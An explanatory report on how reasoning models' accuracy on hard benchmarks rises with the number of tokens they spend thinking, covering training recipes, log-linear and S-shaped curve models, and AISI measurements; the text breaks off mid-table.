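# How much more accurate AI models become on hard problems when they think longer

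## What does it mean for a model to think longer?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate work before it gives an answer. OpenAI released the first widely known one, o1, in September 2024, and by 2026 nearly all leading models worked this way. On hard problems, a reasoning model usually gets more answers right when it is allowed to write more intermediate work, though each further gain tends to require several times as much writing as the last. Researchers plot this relationship as a curve, with accuracy on the vertical axis and some measure of thinking on the horizontal axis. Much of the confusion about these curves arises because "more thinking" can mean several different things.

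### Tokens, chains and the training that made them long

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. It produces them one at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it, including what the model has already written. Each token takes one pass through the network. A model that answers immediately has only a few passes, but if it first writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning, it has 5,000 passes before it answers, and the later passes can use results written during the earlier ones.

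Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, warns against taking "reasoning" literally and describes a reasoning model as one that outputs a trace working through the task step by step. In this report, "thinking" means only producing such a trace. The tokens in the trace are reasoning tokens, and the whole sequence for one problem is the reasoning chain, which many papers call a chain of thought. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, as opposed to the computation used to train it. According to OpenAI's guide for developers, its models write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens on a problem. OpenAI hides these tokens from the customer but charges for them as output.

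Earlier models would also write out some steps if a user asked them to. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, made the chains long and useful. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed recipe in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers started from a base model with no human-written examples of reasoning and had it attempt each question 16 times. A program then checked each final answer against the known one, or ran the code against test cases. Correct answers earned a reward, and so did putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags. The researchers turned the reward $r_i$ of attempt $i$ into a score relative to the other attempts at the same question:

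$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Training then made the tokens in attempts with a positive score more likely, and those in attempts with a negative score less likely. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, then ignoring the reward for tags, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards don't differ, so the model has nothing to learn from. The method therefore needs problems that the model sometimes solves. It also needs checkable tasks, whose results a program can test reliably and with little computation.

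The reward did not depend on the chain's length or content. The chains grew anyway, presumably because attempts that checked a step or tried a second method reached the right answer more often. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its chains, as the model stopped to re-examine steps. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports that accuracy and length both jumped when the researchers raised the cap on each attempt from 32,768 tokens to 65,536 late in the run, so the old cap had evidently been limiting both.

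### The o1 plot and its logarithmic axis

Interest in these curves goes back to two scatter plots in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1. One showed o1's accuracy on the AIME rising with the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and the other showed it rising with test-time compute. In both plots the points lay close to a straight line, but the horizontal axes were logarithmic. ARC Prize, an organisation that runs a puzzle benchmark for AI, noted at the time that this means compute must grow exponentially for accuracy to rise linearly.

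On an ordinary axis, moving one step to the right adds a fixed amount. On a logarithmic axis it multiplies by a fixed amount, usually ten. Take an invented model that scores 40% with 1,000 reasoning tokens, 50% with 10,000 and 60% with 100,000. On a logarithmic axis these three points are evenly spaced and lie on a straight line. On an ordinary axis drawn at one millimetre per 1,000 tokens, they would sit at 1 millimetre, 1 centimetre and 10 centimetres, and the point for 70% would be a metre away. In symbols, with $t$ the number of tokens,

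$$\text{accuracy}(t) = a + b\,\log_{10} t$$

where $b$ is the number of percentage points that each tenfold increase buys (10 for the invented model). This pattern is a log-linear gain. A doubling of tokens buys $b \times 0.30$, or 3 points in this case, whether it is the doubling from 1,000 to 2,000 or the one from 1 million to 2 million.

Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) argues that many readers interpreted the o1 plot too optimistically, because a straight line on a log-x chart looks like steady progress even though the compute required grows exponentially. It also points out that OpenAI put no numbers on the horizontal axis, so outsiders could see that the line went up but could not calculate $b$.

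### Three ways to give a model more thinking

Experimenters can make a model think for less or more time than it otherwise would. They can stop its chain of thought after a fixed number of tokens and make it answer, or block the marker that would end the chain so that it keeps writing. This gives them exact control over length, but it puts the model in situations that were rare in its training, with its work either cut off partway or continued after it would have stopped.

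The second way is an effort setting, which most developers now offer. OpenAI's settings run from "none" to "max", though a given model may not offer all of them. Anthropic's *Effort*, a page of its developer documentation, describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At every level, the model still writes more on hard problems than on easy ones. At lower levels, it also makes fewer and terser calls to tools such as a search engine. The levels don't correspond to fixed amounts of thinking, and Anthropic warns that the same level produces different amounts on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. To plot accuracy against amount of thinking using effort settings, a researcher has to run the model at each level and count the tokens afterwards.

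The third way applies to agents. An agent is a model that software calls repeatedly. The model requests a command, the software runs it and returns the result, and the model continues. The experimenter sets a token budget, the most tokens the model may use on one task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this on a large scale in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Their main experiment used budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, counting input, output and reasoning tokens together, but limited reasoning to 16,000 tokens in any single call. A larger budget therefore allowed more calls, with more commands run and more results read, but not a longer stretch of uninterrupted reasoning. When the accumulated text passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the older part with a summary that the model wrote,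 so that work could continue beyond the length of text the model can read at once.

These methods can give quite different curves for the same model. Suppose a model normally solves a problem after 8,000 tokens. If an experimenter cuts it off at 4,000, it must guess from unfinished work. At a lower effort setting, it may take a more direct route from the start and finish within 4,000, so the effort curve will tend to be higher than the cut-off curve at that point. Token counts also mean different things on the two curves. A forced cut-off sets the same limit for every problem, whereas a point on an effort curve is an average over problems on which the model used very different numbers of tokens. For an agent, 4,000 tokens may not be enough to read the relevant files, so its curve starts much further to the right. But that curve can keep rising for reasons that have little to do with the model's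 own reasoning, since a failed test can reveal an error that the model might never have found by thinking alone.

Feedback alone can substantially change how much a model's accuracy rises with more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many disciplines. They compared scores at 64,000 tokens, a typical budget for that test, with scores at 5 million. The average gain was 15.5 percentage points when the models received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 8.3 when they received only an acknowledgment that they had answered. The models, questions and token counts were the same in both conditions.

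Comparing runs that happened to be long with runs that happened to be short is different from raising the model's budget, and it is misleading. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 real software bugs, changing nothing between runs. The most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the agents more often reopened and re-edited the same files. A long run at a fixed setting is partly a sign that the model is stuck, so this result is weak evidence of what a larger budget would do.

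All three methods can extend serial thinking, in which later steps build on earlier ones. A model can also make parallel attempts, which are separate tries at the same problem, and someone then picks one answer or combines several. On the 2024 AIME, o1 scored 74% with one try per problem and 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 tries.

### The cumulative success curve

For agents, the usual summary is a cumulative success curve: the share of runs that have solved their task by the time they have used $t$ tokens. For tasks scored as simply right or wrong, McFadyen and colleagues compute it over $N$ runs as

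$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if run $i$ ever submits a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $\kappa_i$ is the token count at which it first submits one, and $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose that, of five runs, one succeeds after 200,000 tokens, one after 900,000 and one after 4 million, and two never succeed. Then $S$ is 20% at 500,000 tokens, 40% at 1 million and 60% at 10 million.

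This method needs only one set of runs, at the largest budget, to give the score at every smaller budget as well, assuming the model would have worked the same way under a tighter limit. However, the curve can never go down, because a run that submits the right answer and later replaces it with a wrong one still counts as solved. That is reasonable if something outside the model can recognise the right answer, but lenient otherwise. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most of their benchmarks.

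A plateau is a stretch where more tokens add almost nothing. To have a definite rule, the same researchers measure the slope over the last doubling before the budget runs out:

$$g = \frac{S(\text{cap}) - S(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

The slope of a model's score curve is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. A slope below 1 counts as a plateau. A curve that rose 3 points in its last doubling of tokens has a slope of about 10, so it is still far from a plateau. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes the score at the token cap in such cases as a lower bound on what the model can do.

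### From tokens to hours

A model writes its tokens one after another, so a count of written tokens converts directly into time. The testing firm behind Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* works out the time per task in just this way, dividing output tokens by output speed. At a round figure of 100 tokens a second:

| Tokens written | Time |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 seconds |
| 30,000 | 5 minutes |
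| 65,536 (the final cap in DeepSeek's training run) | 11 minutes |
| 360,000 | 1 hour |
| 8.6 million | 1 day |
| 60 million | 1 week |

Time spent waiting for programs to run comes on top.

The conversion fails badly for an agent's total token count. Each time the software calls the model, it resends the whole history of the task, and the total counts that history again. If every step adds 1,000 tokens to the history, 200 steps add 200,000 tokens, but the model re-reads $1{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 199)$, or 19.9 million. The amount of re-reading grows with the square of the number of steps, at least until the software starts to summarise the history.

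In real logs, the model writes an even smaller share of the tokens. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) examines ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The main conversations came to 992.5 million tokens. Of these, 94.8% were earlier text that the model read again from a stored copy, and only 3.6 million, or 0.365%, were text the model wrote. At 100 tokens a second, that is ten hours of writing, but applying the same rate to the full total would wrongly give 115 days. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports a still smaller share for a company's use of the same agent, with 20.2 million tokens written and 15.31 billion read.

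Re-reading uses computation, so the total number of tokens is a fair rough guide to how much computation a task takes. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that their workload used about 250 kilowatt-hours, and would have used 37 if reading stored text took no energy, though nobody has checked their energy model against measurements on texts this long. But the total is a nearly useless measure of how long a model has been thinking unless we also know how much of the text was re-read and how much was newly written. AISI mentions a recent model that used up to a billion tokens on one task in MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. If that count includes re-read text, as agent totals usually do, and the proportion of re-read text was similar to that in these two sets of logs, the model wrote between 1.3 and 3.7 million tokens, which is four to ten hours of output.

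## Why would accuracy rise with the logarithm of thinking?

A log-linear curve describes average accuracy over a set of problems, and accuracy on any single problem may follow a quite different curve. The model might be unable to solve a problem until it has written enough, or it might have a small chance of finding the answer at every moment. In both cases, accuracy on one problem doesn't follow a straight line on a logarithmic axis, but the average over many problems of very different difficulty does, at least over some range.

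### If each problem needs a certain number of tokens

Suppose every problem has a threshold, so that the model always fails with fewer tokens and always succeeds with more. Accuracy at a given budget is then the share of problems whose threshold lies below it. Owen Cotton-Barratt worked through this case in 2014 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, with research funding in mind rather than AI. If we don't know even the order of magnitude of a problem's difficulty, a simple first guess is to spread it evenly on a logarithmic scale between a lowest plausible value $x$ and a highest plausible value $y$. The chance of success after spending $z$ is then

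$$P(z) = \frac{\log(z/x)}{\log(y/x)}$$

In a follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt applied the idea to whole fields of research, where the spread comes from differences among many problems and not just from uncertainty about one. The same applies to a benchmark. If its thresholds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1,000 to 100 million tokens, a fifth of the problems fall within each of the five factors of ten. Accuracy therefore rises 20 points per tenfold increase, even though each problem jumps from 0% to 100% at a single threshold.

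A log-normal distribution (a bell curve on the logarithmic axis) is a more natural assumption, because real thresholds probably don't cut off sharply at either end. The table's last column assumes such a distribution, with a median of 100,000 tokens and a standard deviation of one factor of ten.

| Token budget | Accuracy, even spread | Accuracy, log-normal spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% | 2% |
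| 10,000 | 20% | 16% |
| 100,000 | 40% | 50% |
| 1 million | 60% | 84% |
| 10 million | 80% | 98% |
| 100 million | 100% | 99.9% |

Between 10,000 and 1 million tokens, the log-normal curve gains 34 points per tenfold increase and stays within about 2 points of a straight line. On a benchmark with 100 questions, chance alone typically moves a score near 50% by about 5 points. So an experimenter who tested only that range would see a straight line, even though the range is the middle of an S-curve and the next tenfold increase adds only 14 points.

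The shape of the curve also depends on the horizontal axis. In the even-spread example, raising the cap from 10 million tokens to 100 million adds 20 points of accuracy, but average use per problem rises only from 2.9 million to 8.7 million because most problems finish early. A curve that is straight when plotted against the cap would therefore bend upwards when plotted against average use, which is what researchers plot when they vary an effort setting.

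Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for thresholds directly. They gave five models from 2024 the same mathematics questions under 31 different instructions, such as to be concise or to use only numbers, which made the written working longer or shorter. On one question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right when it wrote more than about 53 tokens and wrong when it wrote fewer, with two exceptions among the 31 answers. Across all the questions, one length threshold per question correctly classified 90% to 97% of answers as right or wrong. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers fitted and tested each threshold on the same 31 answers, and a question that a model always or never gets right counts as a perfect fit. Most of the written working was at most a few hundred tokens long.

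Sharp thresholds look less plausible on long tasks. McFadyen and colleagues ran each task five times under each condition and counted it as unlocked if the model solved it at least twice. On five of six benchmarks, newer models solved their unlocked tasks in a larger share of runs than older models did. If thresholds were sharp, the older models would have solved their unlocked tasks every time.

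### If every block of work has the same chance

Now suppose that the model has a fixed chance $p$ of solving the problem in each block of work, say each 10,000 tokens, if it hasn't solved it yet. After $N$ blocks its chance of having succeeded is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

With $p$ at 1%, this gives 10% after 10 blocks, 63% after 100 and nearly 100% after 1,000. On a logarithmic axis, this is a steep S-curve that climbs from 10% to 90% over a 22-fold increase in work. A smaller $p$ shifts the curve to the right but hardly changes its shape. So a benchmark of equally hard problems would gain up to about 70 points from a single tenfold increase in work, far more than the 10 or 20 points of a gentle log-linear curve.

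A spread of chances stretches the curve. Take a benchmark with five equal groups of problems, whose chances per block are 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%:

| Blocks of work | Only problems with a 1% chance | All five groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% |
| 10 | 10% | 15% |
| 100 | 63% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 75% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 93% |

From 10 blocks to 10,000, accuracy on the mixture rises by almost exactly 20 points for each tenfold increase in blocks. The gain is steady because at each stage one group of problems is being solved, while the easier groups are finished and the harder ones have barely started.

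Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this mixing effect in data on parallel attempts. They used records of Pythia, a family of small older models, trying 128 competition problems many times each. On each problem, the remaining shortfall shrank exponentially with the number of attempts $k$, as a constant chance predicts. The average over problems improved much more slowly, following a power law:

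$$-\log(\text{average success}) \approx a\,k^{-b}$$

They proved that, for large $k$, this happens if and only if the number of problems with a very small chance $p$ grows like $p^{\,b-1}$ as $p$ approaches zero. With $b = 0.3$, for example, each tenfold increase in attempts halves the left-hand side, which is close to the failure rate once success is high. As $b$ approaches zero, the chances become evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, as in the five-group example. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) also models the spread of chances across questions to forecast success from repeated attempts.

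It is much less clear that one long chain behaves like a series of fresh attempts. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling over Scaling*, assume that it does. Their Test-Time Scaling Performance Model (TTSPM) covers both separate attempts and repeated rounds in which a model rethinks its last answer:

$$F(N) = F_{\max}\,\bigl(1 - (1-p)^N\bigr)$$

$F_{\max}$ is the best performance the model can reach. After $N$ rounds, another round adds $F_{\max}\,p\,(1-p)^N$, so the gain shrinks by the same proportion each time, and the formula gives the point at which another round is no longer worth running. If $F_{\max}$ is 80% and $p$ is 10%, another round after the first 20 adds less than one percentage point.

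For the rethinking case, TTSPM also assumes that a model keeps the right answer once it has reached it. The paper's own results contradict this. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs rethought its answers to the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME over 32 rounds. The share of problems it had answered correctly at least once rose from 30% to 70%, but its current answers were right on 37% after 4 rounds, 27% after 8 and 30% after 32, the same as at the start. A 7-billion-parameter model kept its right answers much better, reaching them on 77% of the problems and ending with them on 73%.

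Wang and colleagues report correlations of 0.77 and 0.80 between the predicted and observed saturation points for parallel attempts. But they estimated each problem's $p$ from up to 32 generations on that same problem, so the correlation is little evidence of how well TTSPM would forecast a run that hasn't happened yet. For rethinking, their stated estimate appears to be inverted. If a model first solves a problem in round $k$, the best estimate of its chance per round is $1/k$, but they give $k/32$, which is 3% for a problem solved in the first round and 100% for one solved only in the last.

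A more basic objection to constant chances comes from *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026), which points out that an unfinished chain may already contain a workable strategy and need only more tokens to turn it into a full proof. The chance of success in the next block is then much higher than it was before the model found the strategy. This combines the two derivations, because the model takes an unpredictable number of tokens to find the idea and then a roughly fixed number to carry it out.

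### If every step has to be right

Longer solutions also offer more places to go wrong. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, build on this with two "laws of reasoning" for an ideal model. They define a problem's complexity $\kappa$ as the number of elementary steps in its shortest correct solution. Under the compute law, the number of reasoning tokens grows in proportion to $\kappa$. Under the accuracy law,

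$$A = e^{-\lambda\kappa}$$

which follows if each step succeeds independently with the same probability and all of them must succeed. At 99% per step, a 100-step problem comes out right 37% of the time and a 1,000-step problem almost never. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to tasks of increasing length for humans.

The two laws compare problems of different sizes, but together they also imply how accuracy changes with the token budget. Suppose each step takes 100 tokens and succeeds 99.9% of the time, and that problem lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10 steps to 1 million. The token thresholds then run from 1,000 to 100 million, as in the first table. With perfect steps, accuracy would be 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at budgets of 10,000, 100,000, 1 million and 10 million tokens. With a 0.1% error rate per step,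 it is 19%, 33%, 35% and 35%. The curve flattens because almost every solution much longer than 1,000 steps contains a mistake, and a larger budget doesn't help a model that never catches its mistakes. If the model checks its work, $\lambda$ falls, and accuracy levels off at a higher value and a larger budget.

Zhang and colleagues can't measure $\kappa$ directly, so they tested two consequences on 11 models. First, models should use more tokens on more complex problems and solve them less often. They wrote 40 questions in 30 versions each, with version 30 applying the same operation 30 times. Ranking the versions by tokens used reproduced their order almost perfectly for ten of the models, and accuracy fell with complexity for all of them. This supports the direction of both laws but not their exact form, since any rising curve for tokens and any falling curve for accuracy would pass the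 test.

The second, stricter test joined two unrelated questions into one. If the laws hold, the token counts should add and the accuracies should multiply. On 250 such pairs, the typical error in the token count was between 32% and 53% of the predicted total, and the errors in the logarithm of accuracy were larger. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 used 1,197 tokens on a squaring question but only 817 on a question that included the same squaring as its second part. Some of the error must be noise, because the researchers sampled only eight answers per question. The laws may still be useful as a training target. When the researchers trained four models on solutions whose lengths did add up, average scores on six benchmarks rose by 3.2 to 5.0 points, compared with 1.7 to 3.0 points for training on other correct solutions.

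Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) later tested the exponential itself in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*. They gave five models simple tasks whose size could be measured exactly, such as adding up a list of numbers. Accuracy decayed approximately exponentially with size, but towards a floor, which the accuracy law leaves out. Two of the four tasks have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would be right about half the time. Output length followed a power law in size, a looser relationship than strict proportion.

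Results from mazes are stronger evidence against the compute law. In *Performative Thinking?* (2025), reasoning length appeared to track a maze's complexity when the maze resembled the training data, but the correlation disappeared on less familiar kinds of maze. Reasoning length is therefore a poor measure of how much work a problem requires.

### Why the line must end, and what log-odds change

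Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a log-linear gain can't continue forever. A model at 50% that gains 10 points per tenfold increase in thinking would reach 100% after five more such increases. Cotton-Barratt's even spread of thresholds can't extend over the whole logarithmic axis, because the shares of problems would add up to more than one. Accuracy has to rise more slowly once the budget passes most of the thresholds.

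Researchers often replace the accuracy $p$ with its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which has no upper or lower limit. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6. A straight line on this scale means that each tenfold increase in tokens multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. If the odds triple each time, accuracy goes from 50% to 75%, 90%, 96% and 99%. A straight line in percentage points drawn through the first two values would reach 100% at the third.

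The scale can even change which problems seem to benefit most. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) compares ordinary chains of thought with methods using 15 to 20 times as much compute:

| Problems | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 94.4% | 96.6% | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Medium | 53.0% | 61.5% | 8.5 | 1.4 |
| Hard | 8.4% | 17.4% | 9.0 | 2.3 |

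The extra compute removed 39% of the errors on easy problems but only 18% of those on medium ones. The paper describes the gains on easy problems as marginal, which is true in percentage points, but someone who needs very few errors may care more about the share of errors removed.

The slope depends on the benchmark as well as the model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits scores with an S-curve whose steepness reflects how widely a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty, and *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) treats a benchmark as a sample from a distribution of difficulties. The same model can therefore have a steeper curve on a benchmark whose tasks are similar in difficulty than on one whose tasks vary widely. Using log-odds doesn't remove this dependence, and it means assuming that accuracy eventually approaches 100%, which is wrong if some questions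 have faulty answer keys or can't be solved by the model at any budget. For training compute, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) instead fits an S-curve whose ceiling can lie below 100%.

### What would tell the explanations apart

Many theories can reproduce the straight line, so reproducing it is weak evidence for any one of them. For example, *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives it by modelling reasoning as a random walk through a network of skills. Similarly, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a single average curve of success against task length can't show whether the risk of failure changes during a task or only differs between tasks. Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish these cases if the runs are independent and some further assumptions hold.

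The same algebra works for token budgets. Suppose a model leaves 40% of problems unsolved with 100,000 tokens and 34% unsolved with 200,000. Give it two separate runs of 100,000 tokens on each problem and count the problems on which both fail. If each problem has a constant chance of being solved per token, two short runs solve as many problems as one run of double length, so both fail on 34%. If each problem has a sharp threshold, the second run adds nothing and both fail on 40%. A figure in between would mean that later tokens build on earlier ones. A figure below 34% would mean that the model gets stuck and does better by starting again.

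This test only works if a model uses its first 100,000 tokens the same way whatever its token limit. Zhao found that a similar assumption, that a model does the early steps of a task equally well however long the task is, fails. On chains of simple arithmetic, the open model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 when it continued to step 48. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A model that is told its token limit might likewise use its early tokens differently, so the test would be cleanest if it hid the limit and recorded when each run first succeeds.

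Existing results suggest the answer varies with the task. In Wang and colleagues' data, 32 fresh attempts produced at least one right answer on more AIME problems than 32 rounds of rethinking did, for both models and both years tested. The gap was 10 to 13 percentage points, or three or four problems out of 30, as expected if these small models tend to get stuck on their earlier answers. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with several shorter ones at the same total budget. Splitting the budget worked best on question-answering benchmarks and worst on tasks where the model changes files or runs programs while it works. Tasks of the second kind should behave more like problems with thresholds, because a fresh run has to redo the earlier work.

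## How much does each tenfold increase in tokens buy on hard benchmarks?

Published estimates of the accuracy gain from each tenfold increase in tokens range from about 1 to about 30 percentage points. The estimates depend on the benchmark, the range of token budgets, how researchers count tokens and what the model is allowed to do with them. The broadest measurements come from the AISI study by McFadyen and colleagues.

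### Seven benchmarks with budgets in the millions

McFadyen and colleagues tested three generations each of two model families, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, released between May 2025 and March 2026. They used five main benchmarks. TerminalBench consists of command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Pro tests changes to real software, and FrontierMath contains expert-level mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The other two were Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, a set of medical conversations on which extra tokens added almost nothing. The researchers also reused AISI's records of up to ten models on two cybersecurity tests. One is a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden string, and the other is The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

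Each model attempted each task five times, and on the main benchmarks it did so both with and without feedback on its answers. Token caps ranged from 5 million on Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million on The Last Ones, with 50 million on the capture-the-flag tasks. The caps include text that the model re-reads.

The researchers compared scores at the largest token budget in common use with scores at their own higher cap to see what ordinary tests miss. The last column below shows the gain per tenfold increase in tokens, calculated by dividing each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which tokens increased.

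| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget | Cap | Average gain | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 6 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 1 |

The estimated gain per tenfold increase in tokens is nearly as large on TerminalBench as on FrontierMath. The measured gain on TerminalBench was much smaller, but it came from only 1.4 times as many tokens, and all six models were still improving at the cap. The estimate is rough because scaling the result up to a tenfold increase multiplies the error by seven, which turns the paper's margin of ±1.0 points into ±7. SWE-Bench Pro scores, by contrast, were almost flat in the range tested.

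The FrontierMath figure is also uncertain. It is based on only 12 problems, so each is worth 8.3 points, and the paper's margin of ±11.0 is almost as large as the gain. The problems are public, so newer models may have seen some of them in training. The best models have also improved greatly since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a score of 98% on the benchmark's hardest tier.

AISI's blog post on this work gives a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks, which differs from the table because the post starts from 1 million tokens and the table starts from 7.3 million and 16 million. The table's starting points are generous. Published TerminalBench tests limit time instead of tokens, and the limit varies by task from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, with a median of 15 minutes. The researchers estimate that models use 7.3 million tokens in 3.3 hours, but the low end of their estimate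 is 0.9 million, which means many published runs stop closer to the blog post's starting point.

The blog's percentages must also be relative increases. It reports gains of about 22% on mathematics and academic questions, but average scores on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam each rose by less than 12 points. FrontierMath rose from about 51% to 62.5%, which is 11.7 points, or 23% of the starting score. If the software figure is also a relative increase, a final average of about 66% implies a score of about 53% at 1 million tokens, so the first tenfold increase added roughly 13 points. The table leaves out most of that gain because its starting points are so late. AISI found that models solved about 8% of the capture-the-flag tasks only after 10 million tokens or more.

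Some of these gains come from submitting more answers. A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, and the run counted as solved if any of them was right. Between the first answer and the end of the run, average success rose by 6.4 points on FrontierMath, 10.4 on TerminalBench, 14.4 on SWE-Bench Pro and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. Models needed three answers to get nine tenths of the improvement on FrontierMath, but 12 or 13 on Humanity's Last Exam, where McFadyen and colleagues describe the process as mostly many short attempts. So a good deal of the 6-point gain per tenfold increase in tokens on Humanity's Last Exam comes from extra guesses, even though the researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions.

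Most runs also ended well before the cap. To save computation, the researchers stopped a run when another model judged three or more consecutive answers equivalent. When models received feedback, this rule ended 31% of SWE-Bench Pro runs, and only 0.3% used all 30 million tokens. The flat curve on SWE-Bench Pro is therefore good evidence of how these models behave when software keeps asking them to try again, but weaker evidence of what they would achieve with 30 million tokens of productive work.

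### How newer models differ at the same budget

A newer model can outscore an older one because it solves tasks the older one can't, because it succeeds more consistently, or because it needs fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues call these reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs. Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on those tasks. Efficiency is the number of output tokens the model needs to solve one.

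The researchers estimated each effect with a regression on release date. Their estimates imply these differences between the oldest and newest models on a task of average difficulty:

| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Output tokens to solve a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | no clear change |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | +49 points | +22 points | 75% fewer |
| TerminalBench | +25 points | +15 points | 33% fewer |
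| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | no clear change |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | 19% fewer |

Greater token efficiency explains little of the newer models' progress on TerminalBench. If efficiency were the only change, their curves would be the old ones shifted to the left, and an older model could catch up by using more tokens. Using a third fewer tokens shifts a curve left by 0.17 powers of ten, assuming total tokens fall in the same proportion as output tokens. At 9 to 13 points per tenfold increase, that shift adds about 2 points, while the share of tasks unlocked rose by 25 points.

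The efficiency figures may understate newer models' savings, because these models unlock harder tasks, which tend to need more tokens. When the researchers compared only tasks that every model had unlocked, the saving fell from 75% to 60% on the capture-the-flag tasks and rose from 33% to 39% on TerminalBench. Efficiency improved on some benchmarks, but less consistently than reach and reliability. On the capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, reach and reliability improved most on the harder tasks.

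On some benchmarks, newer models tend to gain more from each tenfold increase in tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured each curve's average slope from the budget at which the model passed 5% to the point where the curve flattened or reached the cap. Their correlations imply that the newer model had the steeper curve in 12 of the 15 possible pairs of models on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench. On Humanity's Last Exam, the newer model had the steeper curve in 8 of 15 pairs, about as many as expected by chance.

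AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. Still, switching to a newer model is usually better than giving an older one a larger token budget. Anthropic similarly advises its users that a frontier model at low or medium effort often beats an older model at high or maximum effort.

### What a longer chain adds without tools

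AISI's agents could run programs or submit repeated answers, so their slopes don't isolate the effect of a longer reasoning chain. Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating this effect in *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*. They tested 19 open models on five benchmarks, from school arithmetic to graduate-level science. Each model had one attempt per question, and its reasoning chain was limited only by the length of text it could handle. They used each model's architecture to estimate how many arithmetic operations each answer took.

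Accuracy rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the compute models use to answer, then flattens, sooner on easy benchmarks than on hard ones. But each point on the line is a different model, and a model can use more compute because it is larger or because it writes more. So we can't use the line to estimate how much one model would gain by writing ten times as much.

One model in the study, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, does allow a direct comparison, because the researchers ran it at three effort settings:

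| Benchmark | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
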